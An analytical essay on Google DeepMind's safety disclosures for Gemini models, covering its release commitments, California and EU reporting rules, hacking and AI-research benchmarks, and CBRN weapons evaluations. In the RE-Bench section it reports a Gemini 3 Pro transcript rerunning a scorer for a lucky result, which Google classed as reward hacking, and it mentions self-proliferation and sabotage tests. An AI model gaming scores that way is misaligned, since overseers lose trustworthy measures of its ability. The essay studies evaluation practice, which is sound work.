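- publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for all future releases
- name the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model, with the exact dates of testing

A spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

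Google told TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the model's release on 25 March, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a forum post summarising TIME's article. The statement to Fortune was accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean that AISI had tested the model before its release.

### Did Google break its commitments?

The answer depends partly on whether the White House commitments covered 2.5 Pro. They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Google's benchmark table in the April card shows 2.5 Pro ahead of its listed rivals on most of the tests where they had scores. It trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a software engineering test (63.8 per cent to 70.3) and GPT-4.5 on a test of factual knowledge. A model can still be more powerful "overall" despite a few results like these, and Google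 would have found it awkward to advertise the model as the leader while claiming that it fell short of the frontier.

Google's better argument is that it labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. Companies learn from gradual releases, and documentation of a model that is still changing can soon be out of date. In its G7 report, Google called a gradual approach "a critical risk mitigation" and listed the steps as internal testing, then trusted testers outside the company, then a small portion of users. A developer that gives a model to a few dozen trusted testers has good reason to wait before publishing a report on it.

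But 2.5 Pro was well past that stage. People could use it through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. The White House text covers "public releases" and the G7 code covers "significant releases", and neither makes an exception for previews. The glossary of Google DeepMind's 2026 Framework defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", and separates small private releases from general ones to the public. That definition came a year after the dispute, so it doesn't establish what Google meant in 2025, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "release", which includes a preview that the public can use.

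If so, Google owed the public a report on 2.5 Pro, but the three texts set no deadline. On a strict reading, a card 22 days late therefore missed no deadline, and "inaccurate" is defensible in that sense. The defence is weak, because the promise was meant to inform users. The first card also fell well short of the White House list, and later documents could not inform people who were deciding in April whether to rely on the model.

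The charge under paragraph VIII is harder to judge than the letter suggests. The paragraph's words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no outsiders took part, and it doesn't require a separate explanation for every model. In April, Google had described in general terms how external groups, including a government body, tested Gemini 1.5. PauseAI also cites paragraph I in its background document to the letter. Under that paragraph, companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves them wide discretion, so giving AISI the model after release was not in itself a breach. But Google had promised to explain the role of governments, and it had little excuse for leaving a direct question about that role unanswered from April to August.

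Some critics worried more about the precedent than about one late card. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports civil society concern that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a novel way. If an experimental label postpones the duty to report, a company can offer its best model to the public for months without reporting on it, as long as it keeps the label. Google has mostly published cards on the day of release since August 2025, so it has not made a habit of delaying them.

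### What the law now requires

The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Two sets of rules now cover some of those issues. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, binds developers of the most advanced models and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code.

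METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns both sets of requirements into a template for developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, marks which passages come from the code and which from SB 53. The main reporting duties compare as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before the model goes on the EU market |
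| Public | A transparency report, in which large developers summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model report, where necessary |
| Regulator only | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The full model report and its updates, to the EU AI Office |

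The California law would have settled much of the 2.5 Pro dispute. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An experimental label makes no difference if members of the public can use the model for their own purposes. The EU's AI Act leads to a similar result because it counts a model as available on the market even when the company supplies it for free.

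Neither set of rules guarantees the public much detail. SB 53 requires Google to summarise its results but not to give scores or alert thresholds, and it allows Google to redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not require the content-safety tables in Google's cards. A card with a short list of verdicts, like the one for 3.7 Flash, might well be enough to comply.

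The EU code requires more disclosure, but mostly to the AI Office. According to METR, developers must set out their risk assessments and safeguards in the model report and update it after material changes. They must also repeat the full assessment of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore have a much fuller account of a Gemini model than the one on Google's website.

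Bankston's worry about "once per model family" is also relevant to the EU approach. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, later versions developed from the same large training run belong to the same model, so Google could cover a series of related Gemini versions by updating one report. If a version fine-tuned for cybersecurity behaves very differently from the original, the AI Office should learn of it from the update, but the public may not.

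It is also unclear whether Google met SB 53's publication deadline for its more recent releases. The card for Argon is dated 13 days after the first cyber defenders got the model. If they were using Argon to protect their systems rather than mainly to evaluate it, that was probably a deployment under the statute, and the transparency report would have been due on the first day. Google may have published the required information elsewhere, or put the card online before the date it carries. The same question applies to Gemini 4 Carbon, which also went to cyber defenders first.

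## Automated tests of hacking and AI research ability

Google DeepMind tests hacking and AI research ability mainly with automated tasks. The model works on a computer, and a program checks whether it succeeded, or how well. This produces counts and averages, which should be easier for outsiders to check than experts' opinions on weapons knowledge. Google published many of these figures in 2025, but its 2026 cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash have no hacking scores. It also hasn't published the scores that would trigger an alert, so the figures it has published are hard to interpret.

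### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. Google used these exercises for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. Phuong and colleagues described the methods in a 2024 paper, along with tests of whether a model can reason about itself. The early results gave a rough idea of what the models could do, but when Google first tested them, it had not yet said how much hacking ability would be too much.

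The exercises have three levels of difficulty, which Google DeepMind describes in the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card. The easy ones come from InterCode-CTF, a public collection, and are at the level of a college student. Google DeepMind's own staff wrote the medium ones, which are at the level of a graduate student. The hard ones come from Hack the Box, a training platform, and require the skills of an experienced security professional.

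By August 2025 the easy and medium exercises were almost useless for measuring further progress. Deep Think solved 73 of the 76 easy ones and all 13 of the medium ones, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones.

Google DeepMind used the suite to judge whether a model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for autonomous hacking, which concerned attacks on organisations with weak security. It warned that the suite could not rule out that a model had reached the separate CCL for helping human hackers, because a model might greatly help a person with stages of an attack that the exercises left out.

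Google retired the suite three months later, saying it added little to a newer benchmark. This is convincing for the easy and medium exercises but less so for the hard ones, because Deep Think had left ten of them unsolved and a jump from 3 solved to 9, say, would have been informative. Outsiders could also run much of the old suite themselves, since InterCode-CTF and Google DeepMind's in-house exercises are publicly available, but they can't do that with its replacement.

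### The key skills benchmark

Google DeepMind calls the newer benchmark "key skills" and uses it to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker. Its staff studied intelligence on real attacks, chose a representative set with experts' help, and settled on four skills those attacks require: reconnaissance, making hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden during and after the attack. An outside company supplied the challenges, each covering one difficult step in an attack. If a model can do some of these steps, an attacker needs less money and fewer skilled people.

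The challenges are new and private, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. There are 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard challenges, plus 2 very simple ones that Google left out of the totals in its 2025 cards. When Google DeepMind's researchers introduced the benchmark in March 2025, they tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges, none of them hard. The researchers concluded that the model could not carry out a full attack or give much help with a serious one.

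Two months later, Google reported that versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 21 and 22 of 48 challenges, enough to reach the alert threshold. Deep Think then solved 27, of which 6 were easy, 17 medium and 4 hard. The real improvement was probably larger than the difference between these totals, because Google DeepMind said a few challenges had become more realistic, and therefore harder, since the 2.5 technical report, which lowered older models' scores.

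For Gemini 3 Pro, Google concentrated on the 12 hard challenges, and the model solved 11. It solved two of those using shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Experts who read the transcripts for Google DeepMind judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both as intended, so Google counted them. Counting them was the cautious choice, because overestimating a model's hacking ability leads to more safeguards. Without them the score would have been 9, still well above the 6 that Google reported for the 2.5 models. Even when a program does the scoring, someone has to read the transcripts, because a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it.

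Google still judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the CCL, because the model completed none of the 13 newer challenges, which simulate whole attacks. This is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns the help a model gives to people. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model has a one-in-five chance of getting through each. It would complete all four only once in 625 attempts on average, so in 75 attempts it would most likely score zero. But a person working with the model could redo the stage that failed and carry on, and might save a lot of work on the other three. Google had made much the same point about its old suite, warning that tests of autonomous hacking couldn't rule out substantial help to humans.

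Google could have dealt with this by reporting how many stages the model completed in each attack. Its experts may well have considered partial progress, but Google published only the overall result, 0 of 13.

### Why the scores do not compare directly

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. A model's score therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. If the chance of success in each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the challenge in *n* attempts is

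1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will solve it 18 per cent of the time if it has 10 attempts and 78 per cent of the time if it has 75. On 12 challenges of that difficulty, the same model would solve about two with 10 attempts at each and about nine with 75, even though its hacking ability had not changed.

The number of attempts, the number of steps a model may take in each attempt, and the tools it may use have varied a good deal. The table gives the conditions Google reported for the hard key skills challenges.

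| Model | Solved | Attempts per challenge | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 | 50 | 40 |
| 2.5 models, as reported in November 2025 | 6 of 12 | 100 for Pro, 200 for Flash | 40 |
| 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 75 | More than 40; no figure given |
| 3.1 Pro | No score | Not given | Not given |
| 3.7 Flash | No score | Not given | Not given |

In August, Google described Deep Think as better than the 2.5 Pro models on this benchmark as a whole. But in November it reported a score for the 2.5 models that was two challenges higher than Deep Think's. This may be because Google gave 2.5 Pro 50 attempts per challenge in the August tests and 100 in the November ones. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, doubling the attempts from 50 to 100 raises its chance of solving the challenge at least once from 64 to 87 per cent.

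Extra attempts cannot explain the rise from 6 to 11. Google DeepMind writes that the Gemini 3 Pro results benefit from "increased attempt budgets", but according to the same report's appendix, the model had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro or 2.5 Flash. It had more attempts only than Deep Think and the 2.0 models.

The extra tools for Gemini 3 Pro were web search, a tool for reading long files and, on Windows systems, the ability to run Python programs. Some of the five extra solutions may come from these tools and the higher step limit, but Google would have had to retest 2.5 Pro with the same tools and limit to find out how many. I suspect most of the improvement is real, because a rise from half of the hard challenges to nearly all of them is a lot to attribute to a search tool.

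Counting single successes makes sense because an attacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds one time in fifty may still be useful to a criminal, and Google says it raised the number of attempts to detect such rare successes. But in a real network, failed attempts may alert the defenders, and the count doesn't measure how reliable a model is. The first study of the benchmark did report a success rate, which was about 16 per cent (209 of 1,270 attempts) for the experimental 2.0 Flash. A similar figure for Gemini 3 Pro would show whether it solved its 11 challenges routinely or only occasionally.

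Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind checked samples of transcripts, partly by hand and partly with Gemini itself. The automated checks covered 12 kinds of failure, such as hallucinations, trouble with tools and error messages from the test software. When the model produced an invalid command, the software let it try up to five times before the step failed. These precautions matter most for a result like 0 of 13, because a broken test produces the same score as an incapable model.

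### Verdicts with few or no scores

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind reports that the model is better at hacking than 3 Pro, has reached the alert threshold and remains below the CCL. The card gives no score on either set of challenges. In the 3 Pro report, Google had said it hoped to publish more about the 13 simulated attacks, and the number that 3.1 Pro completed would have been the most useful figure in the card. Without it, readers can't tell how much closer to the CCL the model has moved.

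In Deep Think mode, the model reasons for longer. Google found that, after accounting for the cost of the extra computing, the model did considerably worse at hacking in this mode than in its normal one. Google saw no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable, even with a great deal of computing.

The missing scores matter more for hacking than for other risks because 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro have all been above the hacking alert threshold. The gap between that threshold and the CCL is reassuring only while models stay below the threshold. Google therefore has to show directly that each new model is below the CCL, but for 3.1 Pro it published only its conclusion.

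In the Gemini 3.7 Flash model card, Google DeepMind lists about twenty benchmark scores, including 90.7 per cent on complex legal work, but gives its conclusion on hacking in one sentence. It does not report whether the model solved more hacking challenges than 3.1 Pro.

Google's verdict that Gemini 4 Argon might be "approaching" the CCL for hacking is more serious and harder to interpret. The alert threshold is supposed to show that a model might be approaching the CCL, and Gemini models had been above it since March 2025. Taken literally, Google's statement about Argon is weaker than its statement about 3 Pro. But Google also reports a "significant step up in capability", and thezvi takes the finding to mean that Argon may have crossed important thresholds. He also calls the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

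The Argon report has more space for evidence. Google DeepMind gives about two of the report's roughly seven pages on hacking to the assessment against the CCL. The rest cover subjects such as threat models, outside testing and drawing out the model's full ability.

Google included hacking scores in its launch announcement for Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security reports that the model scored 88.2 per cent on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in real software, 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym, which tests working out whether flaws are exploitable, and 71.0 per cent on a benchmark for fixing flaws. Google says the tests were run without guardrails, so the scores reflect the model's abilities before any limits on public use. They are welcome after the bare verdicts for 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, but Google offered them as a reason to use the model. They don't show how close Carbon is to the CCL,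 so it is unclear whether 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym is reassuring or alarming.

### AI research and RE-Bench

Google DeepMind tests AI research ability because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up progress so much that human oversight and institutions could not keep up. Such a model could also help malicious groups develop dangerous AI, or subtly undermine research entrusted to it. Outside testers looked at the risk of sabotage in Gemini 3 Pro, while Google's own tests in this area mostly measure research skill.

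For Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Google had no comparable test of research skill. The closest were the self-proliferation tests in the 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues, which examined whether a model could acquire resources and set up copies of itself without human help. Self-proliferation requires some of the same skills as AI research, such as installing and running software on other machines, but a model could do it without being able to improve an AI system.

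Google tested the 2.5 models on RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its seven tasks takes a human engineer several hours. In one, the model has to make a training program run faster. Google reports results for only five of the tasks because the other two require internet access, which it withholds for security reasons.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calculated the results as follows:

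1. The model attempted each task 24 times, with a limit of two hours per run.
2. Google repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs from the 24. Sixteen runs of two hours add up to a budget of 32 hours.
3. It took the best score in each sample.
4. It used the spread of these best scores to calculate a confidence interval.

The idea is that someone with 32 hours could let the model try 16 times and keep the best solution. In one task, the model can't see its own score, so it can't pick its best run. Google used the average for that task.

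As in the hacking tests, a rare success can greatly affect the score. Suppose one run in 24 is excellent and the rest are mediocre. If Google puts each run back before drawing the next, as is usual with this method, the excellent run will appear in about 49 per cent of the samples. The final score therefore reflects what a model can produce when someone can recognise and keep its best work, and is a poor guide to a typical run.

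Taking the best score also means that a model can score higher by luck. One Gemini 3 Pro transcript includes a note that there was time to run the scoring program once more "to perhaps get a lucky low validation loss". Google DeepMind lists this as an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. The company had looked for the same behaviour in Deep Think's transcripts and found no invalid experiments.

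### Scores above the human reference

On each RE-Bench task, a score of 1 means the model did as well as a human expert's solution. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. The text of the Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't include that model's average, which Google DeepMind published three months later in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, and nothing in its account of the 3 Pro test suggests that it used that mode, so some of the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may come from longer reasoning. The earlier Deep Think's score of 0.96 is a closer comparison for the 1.27, although Google's description of the number of runs changed from "at least 20" to 24.

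A model can average above 1 without beating the human solution on every task. For example, a model that scored 0.9 on four tasks and 2 on the fifth would average 1.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro did particularly well at speeding up the training program, cutting its running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

Google describes this as double the human score, which is right for the final running times. But the model saved 253 seconds and the human solution saved 206, so measured by time saved, the model did only 1.23 times as well. Google doesn't say in the card which measure it used in the average. If the task counted as 2, the other four tasks averaged about 1.09.

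Google placed 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold even though it had scored above the human reference. A threshold well above the reference score of 1 is reasonable because the reference is a good solution to a small problem, while the CCL for automation describes a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind points out that the RE-Bench tasks require little background knowledge of a project, which makes them easier for a model than most real research. Researchers also have to decide what is worth trying and notice when an experiment is based on a mistake.

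The definition itself is ambiguous, because "any team" can mean at least one team or every team, and Google doesn't make clear which it intends. A model might replace a small team that does routine work years before it could replace all of them, so the CCL would be much closer on the first reading.

RE-Bench is less suited to the other CCL in this area, acceleration, which a model reaches if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" to the point where progress is substantially faster than in the past. This depends on what has happened inside AI companies, which no benchmark can measure. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google argued indirectly that a model that does poorly on RE-Bench, which covers only a narrow part of research, is unlikely to speed up progress much. That argument made sense when scores were low, but it is hard to apply to a score of 1.27.

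Google has since changed its approach. For 3.7 Flash it gave no RE-Bench score and argued that the model can complete individual coding tasks but can't combine them into a research project without human help. The Argon report examined how far AI had automated research within the company and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was taking over some components of the work while humans remained involved. This is a better way to assess acceleration because it deals with actual use. The drawback is that outsiders have no access to Google's internal records, whereas they can rerun RE-Bench on a public model.

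### Alert thresholds without values

Google does not give its alert thresholds for hacking or AI research in the Deep Think card, the Gemini 3 Pro report, or the cards for 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, but the published scores limit what they could be. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the hacking threshold when it solved 21 of 48 challenges, so the threshold was at most 21 at the time if it was a simple count. Google judged 3.1 Pro, with an average score of 1.27, to be below the AI research threshold, so that threshold was above 1.27 in February 2026 if Google applied it to the average.

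Readers also cannot tell whether the AI research threshold has stayed the same, because Google did not publish its value in August 2025. That month, Google wrote that Deep Think, which scored 0.96, fell short of the threshold. A threshold of 1 would fit that statement but not the one in November, which described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the threshold with a score of 1.04. There is no evidence that Google raised the threshold as its models improved.

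The CCLs have also lost the few numbers they had. In version 2 of the Framework, the CCL for help with hacking meant cutting the cost of a major attack at least tenfold ("an order of magnitude or more"). The CCL for speeding up AI research meant, for example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In version 3, Google replaced the first with "sufficient uplift" and the second with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The old thresholds were hard to measure, but an outside expert could at least have argued that a model made an attack ten times cheaper.

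Google could publish the rule its experts follow for alerts, or the range of scores that would normally lead to a closer look, even if no single score decides an alert and the experts also consider transcripts and the difficulty of the tasks.

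## Expert tests and laboratory trials on weapons risks

Google DeepMind relies mostly on experts to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, because a program can't judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. In August 2025 it could not determine whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL). In November it placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold, and nine months later it found that the smaller 3.7 Flash was above that threshold. Google had redefined the CCL between the first two assessments, which probably explains more of the change between them than any difference between the models.

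### Four kinds of test

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run, and the only ones that can be scored without an expert's opinion. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind used three outside question sets: an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, and a set of biology and chemistry questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

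These questions test knowledge that an attacker would need but that is not enough for an attack. A low score is reassuring, but the test becomes less useful as models improve because a high score doesn't show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Deep Think scored higher than the next best Gemini model on every set of questions. Gemini 3 Pro then did significantly better on LAB-Bench, but its virology score did not change significantly.

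Google shuffles the answer options and asks each question many times (100 for Deep Think) so that lucky guesses and option order don't distort the score. But repeating the questions doesn't broaden what they test.

Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask. Specialists write them for different kinds of attacker, equipment and intended harm, then judge whether the answers are accurate, complete and usable. They range from questions a layperson might ask to ones that would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations made up of several questions fixed in advance. A real user would change the next question after a poor answer, so a fixed list may understate what the model can provide.

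In the expert red-teaming of Gemini 3 Pro, experts worked through scenarios divided into stages. Each stage came with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide, and the experts tried to get the model to give an attacker something better. The result depends heavily on that summary. If it leaves out material that a determined person could find, the model will look more dangerous than it is. A very good summary written by a specialist may make the model look harmless, even though a beginner would never have found the same pages.

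Experts can tell when a model's answer is wrong and know what to ask next, so they may get far more from it than an untrained attacker could. Expert red-teaming is a good way to find out what a model knows, but it shows less directly who the model would help.

Only a wet-lab trial tests people doing physical work. Researchers randomly give some participants access to AI models and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups carry out laboratory procedures. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better because its members were already more skilled. The trial also tests tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by handling equipment and rarely get from written instructions. But such trials are slow, and researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to substitute safer tasks.

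### Charts for the weakest evidence

As first published, the reports on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 did not state whether the models had reached any CCL, and Google reported no CBRN alert for 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's summary in the Deep Think card, outside groups had concluded that its earlier models could supply knowledge and general strategies but fell short of "actionable, end-to-end, and error-free protocols".

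From Deep Think onwards, the documents compare as follows.

| Evidence | 2.5 Deep Think card | 3 Pro FSF report | 3.7 Flash card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Chart of scores | Chart of scores, with comments on statistical significance | No scores in the CBRN assessment |
| Open-ended questions | Summary in words; no chemistry | Summary in words | Not reported separately |
| Expert red-teaming | 15 experts; findings in words | Findings in words; number of experts not given | Two scenarios; findings in words |
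| Wet-lab trial | None | Preliminary results considered; no figures | None |

Google thus publishes scores for the least conclusive evidence. It named expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for Deep Think's alert, but the only figures it published about the red-teaming were the numbers of experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. The experts estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. According to Google DeepMind, they saw "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches, but disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

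That disagreement can greatly change the estimate of how much risk a model adds. Suppose two experts agree that a model doubles an attacker's chances of success, but one puts the original chance at 0.1 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. The second expert's estimate of the added risk is then ten times the first's. Google could publish the range of these estimates without describing the scenarios, and it is hard to see how the range would help an attacker.

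Google publishes some biology scores for 3.7 Flash, but as evidence of how useful the model is. The benchmark table in that card lists 82.1 per cent on LABBench2, which covers real-world biology research, up from 76.1 per cent for 3.6 Flash. The model also solved 43.5 per cent of the bioinformatics problems that humans find difficult. Neither figure appears in the CBRN assessment further down. General skill in biology is not the same as skill with weapons, but Google used a similar benchmark to assess CBRN risk in Deep Think and 3 Pro.

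The promised FSF report on Gemini 3.7 may contain the figures behind the conclusion about 3.7 Flash. The report has evidently been published, since a later copy of the card links to it.

### From an open verdict to no alert

Google ran its full evaluations on Deep Think because the model differed so much from the versions of 2.5 Pro it had already tested. Experts found some answers more precise and realistic than those of earlier models, but the model did not consistently get them past all the key obstacles. Outside testers reported similar interim results. Deep Think's answers were sometimes specific and usable, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes hinder amateurs, but a developer would not want to rely on them as a safeguard.

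Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold and that more study was needed to determine whether it had reached the CCL. It released Deep Think anyway, with additional safeguards including blocking dangerous answers, automated monitoring of use, human review of suspicious conversations, and closing the accounts of people who seriously misused the model. Google DeepMind argued that building such a weapon would take a long time and many conversations, giving the company more chances to notice the attempt. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch.

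In November, Google reported that later analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the CCL. Google did not describe the analysis or say which version of the Framework it had used. It may have found that the model gave attackers less help than the experts had estimated, or it may have judged the same amount of help against a new definition.

Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were accurate but added little to what was on the web and lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need. The main benefit was saving time. The answers in the nuclear scenarios were also generally usable but contained little new information. Google DeepMind concluded that the model gave "minimal uplift" in all four areas and had not reached the alert threshold.

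The outside testers of chemical and biological risks thought the model might save trained users time, but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. The testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. Google called this consistent with its own findings, which is a fair description of the conclusion, although "moderate" implies more risk than "minimal".

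### The new definition

The CCL has the same name, "CBRN uplift level 1", in versions 2 and 3 of the Framework, but version 3 changed almost every part of the definition. Version 3.1 keeps the wording of version 3.

| | Version 2 | Versions 3 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What kind of help | Significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Uplift in reference scenarios |
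| What follows from it | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The first change makes the CCL easier to reach, because the definition now includes attackers with more money and skill, who could do more with the same information. The last change could work in either direction. Under version 2, Google had to ask how much more capable a model would make an attacker. Expected harm also depends on how often people try and how much damage they would do:

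extra expected harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm from a success

In a hypothetical case, a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If someone tries once every 20 years, the model adds an average of 10 deaths a year. If someone tries every year, it adds 200. The attacker's chance of success triples in both cases, which is a substantial increase, but the expected additional harm differs by a factor of 20.

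Google DeepMind explains the new verdict by saying that the updated Framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", whereas its earlier assessments had focused mainly on a model's capability in isolation. There is a good case for the change, because someone with perfect instructions may still lack materials, equipment or practical skill. Google had already noted in the Deep Think card that real attacks are prone to failure. A threshold that ignores these obstacles could trigger an alert for a model that makes little difference to anyone's ability to cause harm.

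Google acknowledges in the same report that the harm estimates used in the new calculation are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and says it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritize. A threshold based on expected harm measures the right thing in principle, but it requires more estimation by the company's experts, which outsiders are less able to check.

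Probably little of the change from Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro was in the model. Gemini 3 Pro did as well as Deep Think in virology and better on LAB-Bench, so there is no sign that it knew less. Deep Think reasons for longer, which might explain its more detailed answers. But Google later found that Gemini 3 Pro's own Deep Think mode gave results consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

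The red-teaming method also changed. Deep Think's experts estimated an attacker's chances over a whole attack, while Gemini 3 Pro's compared answers with a written baseline stage by stage. Some of the drop from "substantial" uplift in some parts to "minimal" uplift may come from this change. Google did not publish an assessment of Deep Think against the version 3 alert threshold, or of Gemini 3 Pro against the version 2 threshold, either of which could have separated these effects.

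Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution despite the new verdict. But it had prepared a safety case for Deep Think and reported none for Gemini 3 Pro. The Framework doesn't require one for a model that hasn't reached a CCL.

The CCL's definition had not changed when Google tested 3.7 Flash in 2026, so the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is more informative than the one with Deep Think. The experts now found "modest" rather than "minimal" uplift over the web, and the model reached the alert threshold. Google may have moved that threshold, but the change in the experts' findings suggests that the models had become more helpful.

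### How 3.7 Flash could set off the higher alarm and miss the lower level

In the 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind rules out the tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN "with reasonable confidence" but reports that the model has reached the alert threshold for the CCL. One would expect an improving model to reach the TCL before approaching the CCL, since the TCL covers less serious harm.

The two findings are consistent because an alert warns about the period before the next assessment, while the TCL concerns the risk a model poses now. A model could be below the TCL today while progress is fast enough to make the CCL a concern for the next round. Google DeepMind also defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so coming close to the TCL does not by itself trigger an alert.

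The order is still odd. Suppose a single scale could measure capability. If 3.7 Flash is above the alert threshold but below the TCL, and the TCL is below the CCL, then the TCL must lie between the alert threshold and the CCL. If alert thresholds are only "marginally earlier" than CCLs, as Google now describes them, the TCL would be just below the CCL and give hardly any early warning.

A more plausible explanation is that the two levels do not lie on one scale. The TCL covers a "material risk" of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", and the CCL covers additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google may test them with different scenarios, and a model can do better in one than in another. Google doesn't define either kind of harm, so it is hard to say more. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review of the policy, also objects that the two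 levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the Framework doesn't explain the difference in practice.

Google's reasons for the two findings are also hard to reconcile. It says the TCL is ruled out because 3.7 Flash lacks the expert knowledge and usable depth needed to complete "priority harm journeys". But it says the alert was raised because some experts obtained accurate and usable information "across the full harm journey for both tested scenarios". If these are the same scenarios, the two reasons contradict each other on whether the model can take someone through the whole journey.

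The most likely explanation is that the result depended on the user's expertise. The experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details, and their average scores were modest. Google appears to have concluded that an attacker without such knowledge would get stuck. That is reasonable for a lone attacker with few resources, but less convincing for the medium-resourced attackers that Google added to the definition in version 3, because such a group might well include someone with the relevant training.

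Google also treats rare successes differently here than in its hacking tests, where a single success is enough. Several experts succeeded with 3.7 Flash, but the average result helped keep the model below the CCL. The difference is partly justified, because a successful expert brings knowledge that the model lacks. But the average alone can't show how dangerous the model would be when used by the few people most able to exploit it. Knowing how many experts succeeded, and in which fields, would help readers judge that.

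If Google had found that 3.7 Flash reached the TCL, it would have had to assess the risk remaining after safeguards and have an internal body accept that risk before release. The alert alone requires neither step. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which covers the successor released a few weeks later, relies on the company's assessment of 3.7 Flash.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCL for biological information. Earlier verdicts were less specific and covered all four kinds of weapon together. Google had gone further with Deep Think, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL under the old definition.

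As with hacking, "approaching" adds little information to an alert, and 3.7 Flash had already triggered one. As a new flagship, Argon might be much closer to the CCL than the smaller 3.7 Flash was, but readers would need red-teaming results for both models on the same scenarios to tell.

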